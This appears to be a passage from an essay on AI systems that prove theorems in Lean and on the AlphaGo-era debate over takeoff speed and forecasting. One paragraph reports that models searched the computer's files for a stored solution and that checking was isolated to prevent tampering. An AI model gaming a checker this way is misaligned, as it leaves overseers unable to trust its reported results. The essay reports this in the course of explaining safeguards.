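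AlphaProof's record on research problems supports this reading. It proved 50 of 100 formal conjectures whose solutions are already known. h1 matched that score with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, at an estimated limit of 30 cents per problem. A newer model can also make up for missing structure. With Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean, which breaks problems into parts, proved ten of 23 graduate-level theorems, and h1 proved nine. When Moalla and colleagues switched h1 to Claude Opus 4.8, it proved thirteen. MerLean might have improved with the new model too, so this doesn't show that its structure had become useless.

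The lesson is less clear for search itself, because AlphaGo's tree search was a general method that improved with more computing power, and h1 also gets better results by searching for longer. The evidence counts mainly against search plans designed by people. But Moalla and colleagues admit that h1 also relies on human design, since people chose its tools and wrote its long instructions.

The case for elaborate search is strongest for the hardest problems, where the evidence is also most limited. Coordination and AlphaProof together saved money on Erdős 125 and 138, but two problems are too few to show whether this would hold for hard problems in general. Most problems remain beyond both approaches. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight of 236 open targets, or 3.4 per cent, including the conjecture about 4, 16, 63, 249 and 984. This rate is close to AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5 per cent on a different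 set of problems.

Larger projects may also need coordination. h1 works on a single file, but a large formal proof can fill many. Moalla and colleagues mention that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Moalla and colleagues would rather let such agents communicate freely than assign them a fixed hierarchy, but this idea has not been tested with h1.

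All of these systems, simple or elaborate, keep an exact checker. How much the checker helps depends partly on whether the program makes the model use it. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Anthropic's coding program and 73 when that program had h1's instructions and Lean tools. In h1, where a rejected proof always starts another round, the model solved 83.

The checker also needs protection. Moalla and colleagues saw models search the computer's files for a stored solution, and Adamczewski compiled and checked proofs in separate, isolated environments so that a model couldn't tamper with the result. Faulty formal statements remain a problem. h1 once "disproved" a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of spaces, because the person who wrote it in Lean had left out a condition.

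## What Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano concluded from AlphaGo

People were arguing about what AlphaGo implied for AI in general years before language models could attempt open problems in mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took it as evidence that a single project could quickly surpass human ability. The economist Robin Hanson thought it changed little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was impressed but expected smoother progress in fields that already had more people and money.

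Part of the disagreement comes from treating two facts about AlphaGo as one. It beat the best human players only slightly earlier than the trend in computer Go suggested. Its successors then became far stronger than those players and, by Christiano's estimate, ended up about ten years ahead of the trend.

### Yudkowsky's case for sudden gains

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI system could "foom", meaning grow in ability so quickly that it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it because he expected a capable AI to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies, so no single team could get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a system's basic design mattered more.

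Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, as evidence for his side. DeepMind discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a stronger program, with a simple design and without a market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky's earlier case for foom had relied mostly on AI that improves itself. But people made the improvements to AlphaGo, so he concludes that very fast gains don't need self-improvement.

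The claim about human knowledge holds up fairly well, since AlphaGo Zero soon overtook a similar network trained on human games. But the claim about speed leaves out the decades programs took to get from beginner to strong amateur level.

The simple design also needed hardware that few others had. The three-day training run produced about nineteen games a second. Each game took about 80 seconds (roughly 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each), so about 1,500 searches must have been running at once. Yudkowsky allows for this, writing that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both.

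Yudkowsky also concedes that AlphaGo is clearly not a general AI. But he says Hanson expected even general AI to advance slowly, one subject at a time, with help from a large economy. Yudkowsky argues that if Hanson were right, an AI without generality should not have advanced the way AlphaGo did. This may not follow, because AlphaGo may have advanced so fast because Go is narrow, with exact rules and unlimited practice.

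Yudkowsky answers that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game. The wider world may contain essential facts that AI can learn only slowly, but he asks anyone who relies on that assumption to state it openly and watch for evidence against it.

An anonymous commenter under the essay compared AlphaGo Zero's learning with that of humans by counting games. Assuming 120 million players in history and 44,000 games each, humanity has played about five trillion games of Go. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million, a million times fewer, but still more than a hundred times as many as one serious player plays in a lifetime. Other commenters objected that the number of games matters little for people, who also improve by solving set problems and discussing positions.

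### Hanson's replies

Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of a familiar kind. Programmers have long had simple, general methods that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Most useful software combines many such methods, and the hard part is managing the combination. He expected a system that could do most of the work in an economy to need many parts as well, so one more good tool would be weak evidence about whether a single team could build it.

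Hanson compared a broadly capable AI system to a nation, and a Go program to a single product. One invention can transform a product, but nations grow more steadily because they combine the work of many firms that share ideas. On this view, a sudden gain in Go is fairly normal for a narrow piece of software. Hanson said that data on many software projects would sway him if it showed that some group of AI advances was unusually large and broad.

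In a later post, Hanson also argues that one large gain in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often gains of each size occur, just as one very large earthquake shouldn't much change the estimate for earthquakes. He says two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Invented figures show how this can work. Suppose a given field has a 2 per cent chance of a big jump per decade if AI progress is smooth, and a 20 per cent chance if it is lumpy. Someone then watches 20 fields for a decade.

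| Fields with a jump | Chance if progress is smooth | Chance if progress is lumpy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 27% | 6% |
| 2 of 20 | 5% | 14% |

One jump favours the smooth view by almost five to one, while two jumps favour the lumpy view by more than two to one. But someone who looked only at Go would count the one jump as ten-to-one evidence for the lumpy view. Hanson's argument therefore requires counting the fields where nothing dramatic happened.

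Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. More important papers tend to get more citations, and citations are distributed across papers nearly as unevenly in one discipline as in another, with few exceptions. If AI advanced in unusually big leaps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected that they would not. He later added that the test would miss big leaps if citations depended on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance, though he thought this unlikely.

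### How far AlphaGo broke the trend

Hanson was willing to treat AlphaGo Zero as a large gain, but the first AlphaGo is a less clear case. The day before its match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that a fair comparison with earlier programs must allow for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best rival programs. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 members, while Facebook had only one or two people on its Go program, which had still gained two or three dan ranks in a few months.

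In September 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, three researchers who forecast AI progress, returned to the question online. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year since 1980. By 2012 they had reached 4 or 5 dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui came nearly four years later and was four or five stones stronger, though one of those stones came from extra computing power during games. On these figures, AlphaGo reached professional strength close to the date implied by the earlier trend.

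The later versions were another matter. Christiano's estimate for the strongest one goes as follows:

1. Before AlphaGo, programs gained about 200 Elo points a year.
2. The final self-play program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress.
3. Only five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead of schedule.
4. At least two of those years came from more hardware during games, and self-play tends to exaggerate rating gaps at the top.

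With these corrections he estimated seven to nine years, though his best guess was ten. He called this program AlphaZero, but the ratings he used are AlphaGo Zero's.

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress because he worried that somebody had chosen them in hindsight to make progress look predictable. Christiano replied that a "stone" meant a fixed gap of about 230 Elo points, and that his graph of progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That answers the objection in this case, but Yudkowsky also had a more general one.

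Yudkowsky argued in a discussion with Christiano the same month that after any breakthrough, people can look back and find something that rose steadily. His example is a nuclear reactor, in which each split atom causes others to split. The reaction dies out if each causes 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. A graph of that average would look smooth, while a graph of the reactor's power would not. AlphaGo, in his view, added very little to existing technology, yet it broke the trend in playing strength.

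DeepMind's own ratings show that what people conclude from AlphaGo depends heavily on how they divide up the record. The last column below converts each gain into years at Christiano's rate of 200 points a year.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Gain | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best rival | 2015 | Just under 2,000 | – | – |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | About 1,200 | 6 |
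| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 595 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 1,119 | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 327 | 1.6 |

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls an advance a substantial discontinuity if it arrives at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend in one step. No single step in the table is that large. But if DeepMind had said nothing until October 2017, the public would have seen sixteen years of progress arrive in two, which would easily qualify. So whether AlphaGo counts as a jump or a very steep climb depends on when DeepMind chose to publish. Either way, programs gained about 1,000 points a year between the Fan Hui version and AlphaGo Zero, five times the earlier rate.

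AI Impacts never made this calculation, because Go is not among its 21 case studies. It did study chess, and found no ten-year discontinuity in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, at least in playing several games with one system, but states that AI Impacts had not investigated it. Neither side can therefore cite this research for a finding on Go.

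The study gives a rough idea of how common big jumps are elsewhere. Large, clear jumps, each worth at least a century of earlier progress, accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress in the 38 trends it examined. The researchers had picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

### What forecasters expected

Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo only a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol. Public forecasts on 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, were much higher, at 65 per cent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64 per cent on Metaculus, a similar site. Both had been fairly stable for weeks.

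Yudkowsky replied that these sites accept forecasts from anyone and that he had meant superforecasters. His only example was one forecaster's comment, which he was not certain he had read at the time. He had lost money betting against AlphaGo, which is better evidence that he was surprised.

By March, however, AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was public. When the news came out in January, one expert told the Future of Life Institute that superhuman Go now seemed quite likely to be within reach. Forecasts from before the announcement are a better test of whether AlphaGo broke the trend, and they vary widely.

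Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go in 2011 and got a date of 2015 for superhuman play. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Michael Bowling, a researcher on game-playing AI, said in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another ten years.

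AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, a year later than Yamashita had forecast and about eight years earlier than Bostrom had, although both men were extrapolating a trend in Go. Brundage points out that progress slowed for a while after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise. The forecasts are so far apart that AlphaGo can look expected or surprising depending on which one a writer quotes.

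### Why money and effort might smooth progress

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version, because it is easier to build. Since slightly weaker AI would also be extremely useful, he expects it to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrives. He makes this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the debate, Christiano gives about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI's impact arrives suddenly.

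Christiano attributes AlphaGo's leap to how very few people had invested in Go. In a further discussion with Yudkowsky in November 2021, he said a giant leap would surprise him if many people were working on a problem and making slow, steady progress. He argued that many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. Neither condition held in computer Go, so a large company could enter and quickly make gains that nobody else had been able to afford.

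Chess fits this explanation, since people worked on it more and for longer, and chess programs' ratings rose without a ten-year jump. But programs can also judge positions much more easily in chess than in Go, so progress in chess might have been smoother even if both games had received the same funding.

Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from just 100,000 frames. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the best version of DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as much practice. Christiano was not very surprised. He guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains on the same measure, and few people were competing on it.

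Yudkowsky then asked why the research that leads to general AI couldn't be equally neglected. Christiano agreed that his view depends on that research not being neglected. He expected anything close to AI that transforms the world to attract far more work than language models had in 2021. If a clever idea in an uncrowded field produced a major commercial use of AI, he said, that would seriously challenge his view. So the two disagree partly about investment, which people can measure before general AI arrives.

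Christiano conceded in the September discussion, however, that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero's play did, the change would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky thinks that some abilities have a threshold, as the reactor did, and that more funding beforehand wouldn't make crossing it gradual.

The 2022 summary describes much of the debate as "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one comparison with another. Yudkowsky offers AlphaGo, nuclear weapons and the evolution of humans from apes. Christiano offers chess programs, ships and the Industrial Revolution. The summary treats AlphaGo as a genuine discontinuity, but adds that with so many possible comparisons, people can get whatever answer they want. Christiano's rule about money and effort is more useful than either list, because it gives a reason for putting a new case in one group or the other.

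### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

Around 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI Impacts' study of discontinuities, reread Yudkowsky's essay and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. A standard transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks. A year later it was much better, mostly because OpenAI had made it bigger.

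Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the rest, since GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised programs on many tasks. Another year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its rivals, a much smaller lead than the ten years Christiano allowed the Go programs.

If GPT-3 counts as a second large gain, then by Hanson's own rule it carries more weight than AlphaGo Zero did alone. It also did many kinds of work with text, which weakens his objection about narrow tasks. Christiano said that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a lot of progress but took about a hundred times the spending. Yudkowsky doubted that any standard measure captured the change in quality that people noticed between the two models.

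One part of the 2017 argument does not apply to GPT-3, which learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding what people knew about Go. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay predicted this difference that year. The commenter wrote that everything a Go player needs is on the board, but most of what people know comes from other people, and a general AI would have to learn it from them too.

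## Whether the game systems and the hybrids belong in one reference class

Christiano sorted past cases by how much money and effort a field had already attracted, because he thought this determined how suddenly progress came, but other people sort them differently. AlphaGo played a board game, used tree search, came from DeepMind, learned from results nobody could dispute, and arrived late in a poorly funded field. AlphaProof fits most of this description. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that proved all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad in a simple loop, fits hardly any of it, although it got further than AlphaProof.

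### What makes a class useful

A young driver's chance of a crash depends on which group of drivers the insurer compares her with. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a group of similar cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the other main accounts of probability have versions of the same problem. One such account is subjectivism, which defines a probability as a person's degree of belief.

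A forecaster can't avoid choosing a reference class by calling her forecast a personal judgement. If she believes that AI will pass the best chemists within two years, and her reason is AlphaGo, she has already chosen one. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) similarly argues that reinterpreting probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help, because the hard part is deciding which facts should constrain those beliefs.

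In an ideal reference class, every subgroup would have the same record as the whole, so dividing the class further couldn't improve a forecast. Roth and Tolbert point out that people can't find such a class with finite data, or even confirm that they have one, because they would need to check every possible way of dividing the cases. A more practical standard is that a past case is a good guide if whatever caused its outcome is also present in the new case.

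### Possible causes of speed

The table compares five systems, or pairs of systems, on seven features that might explain how fast they improved.

| Possible cause | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | AlphaProof | AlphaProof Nexus | General model in h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Rules of Go | Rules of each game | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Self-made training problems | Self-play, after learning from human games | Self-play only | Variants of human problems, plus translations | No further training | No further training |
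| Human data at the start | 28.4 million positions | None | Text, code and 300,000 proof steps | Data behind Gemini and AlphaProof | Data behind the general model |
| What search adds | At least 500 Elo points | 2,130 Elo points in Go, 478 in chess | About 6 problems in 100 for 16 times the search | Lower average success on nine problems, but higher on Erdős 125 | About 51 problems in 100 over a single attempt, with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
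| Possible next moves | About 250 | About 250 in Go, 30 in chess | Any Lean tactic, six at a time | Any edit to a Lean file | Any edit to a Lean file |
| Computing | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs during play | 5,000 TPUs for AlphaZero's self-play | 80,000 TPU-days of main training | A few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem | About $8 per Olympiad problem with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Base model improves for other reasons | No | No | Partly, through Gemini | Yes | Yes |

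The figures for search in the AlphaProof and h1 columns come from tests on the same 100 problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a collection of research conjectures in Lean, including these 100, which have known solutions. AlphaProof, without its extra training on variants, proved 43.1 per cent with 1,000 search passes and 48.7 per cent with 16,000, a gain of about 1.4 percentage points per doubling. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a single turn to write each proof, without feedback from Lean, and scored 22.2 per cent over ten runs. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus scored 66 per cent.

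Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 on the same problems. The model matched the 66 per cent with a limit of $25 per problem, a quarter of the limit for DeepMind's system, and reached 73 per cent with a limit of $150. Its score more than tripled once it could read Lean's errors, use tools and keep working. This resembles the large gap in Go between a network alone and the same network with search. But h1 had no search tree, and part of the gain came from spending more on each problem.

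The systems differ most clearly in the last row. AlphaZero could improve at chess only through more chess training or changes to its own design. A program like h1 improves whenever a company releases a better general model. AlphaProof is in between, because it had its own network and training but relied on Gemini for translations and variants.

One cause may matter more than the other six combined, so counting the rows on which two systems match wouldn't settle whether they belong together. People who group the hybrids with the game systems give most weight to the checker, while those who separate them give most weight to the base model and the human data.

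### The argument for one class

AlphaProof and AlphaZero improved by nearly the same process, in which a network learned from its own searches and an exact program supplied the results. Both kept improving within a single run without new ideas from their makers.

Because Lean checks every proof, a company can give a system more practice by buying more computing power. AlphaGo Zero's rapid improvement would then have little to do with Go itself, and a similar system could improve quickly in any subject with an exact checker.

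The best reply is that AlphaProof, unlike AlphaZero, also needed human problems to practise on. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) describes it as training on "millions of self-formulated problems", which sounds much like self-play, but Gemini had translated most of those statements from problems written by people.

AlphaProof's uneven results support this reply. It used the same checker and training loop for every branch of mathematics, but with its largest budget it solved about 76 per cent of past Olympiad problems in number theory and only 20 per cent in combinatorics. Its practice problems in combinatorics may have been worse, or the subject may suit Lean less well. Either way, an exact checker was not enough for fast progress in combinatorics.

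Defenders of a single class can answer that AlphaGo also needed human games until DeepMind removed them two years later. Gemini already writes hundreds of thousands of variants of one problem for AlphaProof. If a future system could invent useful problems from the start, the difference between the two kinds of practice would mostly disappear. That is a reasonable hope, but inventing a good problem is harder than starting another game of chess, because a program can produce endless true statements like 2 + 3 = 5 and learn almost nothing from proving them.

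### The argument for separate classes

By the end of 2025, several methods had produced similar results in mathematics. Ju and colleagues report that Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to use tools as it writes proofs, solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam contest. AxiomProver and the open-source system Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

Numina-Lean-Agent ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a general coding program, with tools for consulting other models. For the hardest problem, its makers switched to a design in which a coordinator divided the proof among several agents. They also gave the system a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. Moalla and colleagues later ran GPT-5.2 alone in h1, and it solved all twelve problems in one run each. The run on the hardest one cost $81.52.

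Claude Opus 4.5 solved only seven of the twelve in h1. GPT-5.2 had the same tools and the same kind of loop, so the difference between the models probably explains the other five. The pattern is similar on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

| Model | Problems solved | Budget or cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5, published result | 34 | Not reported |
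| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | 43 | $14.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 | 81 | $113 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 | 90 | $38 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, beat Leanstral, a system Mistral developed for writing proofs in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved nine more problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro at about a third of the cost, with no change to the method around it.

A forecast of a hybrid's progress therefore has to include the progress of general models, and AlphaGo's record contains no information about that.

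*LEVER* (2026), however, describes a recent system that still uses explicit search, over an AND/OR graph. A theorem may have several possible proofs, only one of which has to work (the "or"), and each proof may depend on several smaller claims, all of which have to hold (the "and"). The search determines which claims to work on and which proofs to abandon.

In each step of this search, a language model can look up theorems, run calculations and compile Lean before it submits a partial proof or reports that the claim is false. Each step of AlphaGo's search evaluated one board position with fixed networks and a quick rollout. *LEVER* therefore keeps the structure of a search, but far more of the work happens inside the language model.

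The best argument for a single class is that general reasoning models also learn from exact results, as DeepSeek's R1 did without a search tree. Tree search may have been only one way to organise this kind of practice, and AlphaGo and the reasoning models may belong together because they could all practise on tasks with exact results.

This is a good reason to keep AlphaGo in mind when asking what practice can achieve, but a weaker reason to use AlphaGo's timings. A reasoning model starts from a huge amount of human writing, and we can't tell from its final scores how much came from that writing and how much from practice. AlphaProof belongs with AlphaZero when we study the effect of one training run, with allowance for AlphaProof's human material. But the systems of 2025 and 2026 fit better with general language models when we estimate how many months pass between one level of mathematics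 and the next.

### The crossing times and their endpoints

A forecaster who still wants to use the game systems must choose among their crossing times. AI Impacts has compiled five, including about 49 years for chess and over 30 years for Go.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for the crossing, counting from 1956, when Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated his program on television. It's unclear how well the program played, so AI Impacts also gives a more cautious figure of over 33 years. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former state champion, although he did not win that title until 1966.

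The upper point is 1994, when the checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Tinsley was much better than any other human player, so the crossing might have ended earlier if the second-best player had set the upper point.

The StarCraft figure ends at a lower level of human skill. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, gives about 21 years, though his dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart. He starts in the year the game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs told him that a program could probably have beaten a new player from the beginning. He ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz 5–0. Komincz seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, so he was a strong professional but not the best player. The start date is also for the original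 StarCraft, while the match was played in its sequel, StarCraft II.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled images. In the usual test, a person or program suggests five categories for an image and succeeds if one is correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the bottom of the human range at 19 per cent, the median error rate of five people who tried the task. AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent. Another network completed the crossing three years later, in 2015, with 4.5 per cent, slightly better than the 5.1 per cent of a trained human annotator.

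One annotator's accuracy is weak evidence of the best people can do. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues) compared programs with five trained people over a year. Only the latest models from 2020 matched the best of the five, and people were still more accurate on images of objects. If the crossing ended in 2020, it took eight years rather than three. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines a beginner as making about twice as many errors as a typical person, and superhuman performance as making half as many. By those definitions, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017.

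The same essay gives 18 years for limit hold'em, a form of poker. It counts from 1997, when the program Loki played better than average, to 2015, when Cepheus was effectively unbeatable. But Polaris, a program the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of professionals. Ending the count with Polaris would give about ten years.

The three board games have a median crossing time of 38 years. Adding StarCraft and ImageNet lowers the median to about 30, and adding poker as well lowers it to 25. These medians are inexact because the figure for Go is a minimum. Go programs could have reached beginner level at any time between 1968 and 1987. If they reached it in 1970, the crossing took 47 years, and the median for the three board games rises from 38 to 47.

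Changing the starting level makes a much bigger difference. In 1978 the program CHESS 4.7 won a game against the Scottish master David Levy but lost the match (Internet Chess Club, 2025). For players around club level, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts with a home chess computer rated 1631 in 1984.

| Starting point | Chess, ending in 2006 | Go, ending in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
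| Beginner | 49 years | Over 30 years |
| Around club level | 22 years | 19½ years |
| First win over a master or professional | 28 years | 19 months |

The last two chess figures are in the wrong order because they come from different machines. The 1984 computer had a simple processor running at 4 MHz, and CHESS 4.7 had beaten a master six years earlier. A list of home computers therefore gives a later starting date than a list of the best programs of any kind.

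In Go, the crossing took 30 years if it starts at beginner level, but 19 months, about a nineteenth as long, if it starts at the first win over a professional. The longest crossing among the three board games is only about 1.6 times the shortest when all three start at beginner level. Moving the starting point in Go can therefore change the number used in a forecast far more than replacing Go with chess.

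The choice of game matters more near the top of the range. From the first win over a master or professional, chess took about 18 times as long as Go. Part of that gap comes from differences between those first wins, since CHESS 4.7 won one game in a match it lost, whereas AlphaGo beat its first professional 5–0. But even the nine years from Deep Thought's win over a grandmaster to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov are nearly six times AlphaGo's nineteen months.

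This gap is hard to explain if AlphaGo's speed came from its exact checker, because chess had exact rules too. The chess programs of the 1980s mostly relied on hand-made formulas and faster processors, and they came before modern networks and the hardware to train them. An exact checker seems to speed up progress only when there is also a method for learning from it and enough computing power to use that method.

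### Testing the timings on mathematics

GPT-4 could solve most school word problems in March 2023. Suppose a forecaster had regarded it as a beginner in competition mathematics. Adding the 38-year median would have led them to expect AI to match the best Olympiad contestants in 2061, while adding AlphaGo's 19 months would have given October 2024. The first reported full marks came in July 2026, 40 months after March 2023.

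The forecast of 2061 used the appropriate starting point and was off by almost 35 years. The forecast of October 2024 was off by only 21 months, but its smaller error is partly luck, because it applied a figure that starts from professional level to a system at beginner level.

A fairer comparison starts when the hybrids were already strong. They took two years to get from AlphaProof's silver-medal score to complete proofs of every problem on an Olympiad exam, which is close to AlphaGo's 19 months. But a close match with one case is weak evidence, particularly when the comparable period in chess lasted at least nine years. The hybrid and AlphaGo periods also measure different things, because AlphaGo was one project, while the record in mathematics passed between companies and between methods.

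Could statistics choose the class instead? In 2009 Cheng proposed a method for legal cases that compares reference classes in the way statisticians compare models. A University of Kent blog post on the idea notes that it would at least let people choose consistently. The main tool is Akaike's information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra complexity. For averages of crossing times, one form is

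AIC = n · ln(S / n) + 2k,

where n is the number of cases, S is the sum of the squared differences between each time and its class average, and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data. A lower score is better. Dividing the cases into more classes usually reduces S, but each extra class average adds one to k.

If we take the five times from AI Impacts as 49, 38, 30, 20 and 3 years, their average as a single class is 28 years. Putting the three board games (49, 38 and 30) in a separate class gives an average of 39 years for them and 11.5 for the other two.

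| | One class | Board games separate |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared differences, S | 1,234 | 326.5 |
| Quantities estimated, k | 2 | 3 |
| AIC | 31.5 | 26.9 |
| AIC corrected for a small sample | 37.5 | 50.9 |

The basic criterion favours two classes, but the standard correction for small samples, which adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1), makes it strongly favour one. With only five cases, the answer depends on the correction, so the method can't settle whether even the existing cases belong together, and it would be even less useful for a new kind of system.

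### Which cases people count

The crossing times appear to shrink as the starting dates become more recent, from 49 years for chess to three for ImageNet. This could be because AI progress is speeding up, or because of when the list was made. AI Impacts compiled it in 2020, so it could include only crossings that had finished by then. A listed crossing that began in 1998 could have lasted 22 years at most.

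| Task | Start | Longest possible crossing by 2020 | Actual crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956 | 64 years | 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 63 years | 49 years |
| Go | 1987 at the latest | At least 33 years | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 22 years | 20 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 8 years | 3 years |

Even if AI progress had not sped up, a list of completed crossings would tend to show shorter times for tasks that started later. A crossing that began with GPT-4 could have lasted at most 43 months by October 2026, and the one in mathematics took 40. People compare mathematics with Go now because AI has matched the best contestants. If AI had stalled at bronze-medal level, mathematics would not be on the list.

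A fair list would include tasks that AI has started to learn but not finished. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives two examples. When the essay appeared, robots were still below human level at handling objects, except in specific tasks. Programs for summarising text had taken 14 years to get from beginner to average human level, and the author did not consider them superhuman. AI had not finished crossing the human range on either task, so an average of finished crossings would have left both out.

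Fame adds a further bias, because people remember AlphaGo's matches much better than the nine years in which Go programs slowly gained eleven amateur ranks. AlexNet is also famous for a sudden advance, but its result was much less dramatic than its reputation. Every team in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests mislabelled at least 25 per cent of images, and AlexNet cut this to 16.4 per cent in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that this was less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The earlier trend covers only two years of contests, so it is a poor basis for judging how unusual AlexNet was.

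The older cases may overstate how long a new crossing would take. Draughts and chess programs began on the computers of the 1950s, and their long crossings include decades of waiting for better hardware, which a new hybrid won't repeat. A crossing in a new subject with modern hardware will therefore probably take less than the median of 38 years, but longer than it did in the most famous successes.

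### What each view predicts for a new subject

If researchers want to build an expert system for a new subject, a forecaster who groups the hybrids with the game systems should first ask whether the subject has an exact checker. A forecaster who groups them with general language models should ask how much people have written about the subject and how quickly general models are improving at related work.

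| New subject | Forecast from the game systems | Forecast from general models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker and plenty of human writing | Fast | Fast |
| Exact checker but little human writing | Fast, once someone pays for the practice | Slow at first |
| No exact checker but plenty of human writing | Slow | About as fast as general models improve |
| Neither | Slow | Slow |

"Fast" here means that a system reaches the level of the best humans about two years after its first expert-level result, as happened in Go and competition mathematics. Mathematics has both Lean and a large written record, so the two forecasts agree there, and another record score would do little to show which forecaster is right.

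A subject with a checker but few written examples would be more informative. One example would be a company that designs circuits in a private language and has a program that proves whether each circuit meets its specification. General models would have seen almost none of that language. If a system practised with the checker and surpassed the company's best engineers within two years, while general models remained poor at the work, the game systems would have been the better guide. If practice achieved little until a stronger general model arrived, the forecaster who relied on general models would have been right.

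Historical research would test the opposite combination, because it has an enormous literature but no program can decide whether an account of the causes of a war is correct. On the game-based forecast, progress should slow near the level of the historians who judge the work, since their judgements are the only reward, whereas on the other forecast the systems should keep improving as general models improve. The result would be difficult to measure, because historians would have to compare accounts without knowing who or what wrote them, and might still disagree.

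A test within mathematics would need fewer resources. Researchers could train one copy of a general model with Lean for a year, keep another copy unchanged, and then compare both with the newest general model in the same loop and on the same budget. If the trained copy beat the new model, practice with a checker would have contributed more than a year of general progress. DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over Leanstral 1.5 is weak evidence for the opposite result, because the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a proper test.

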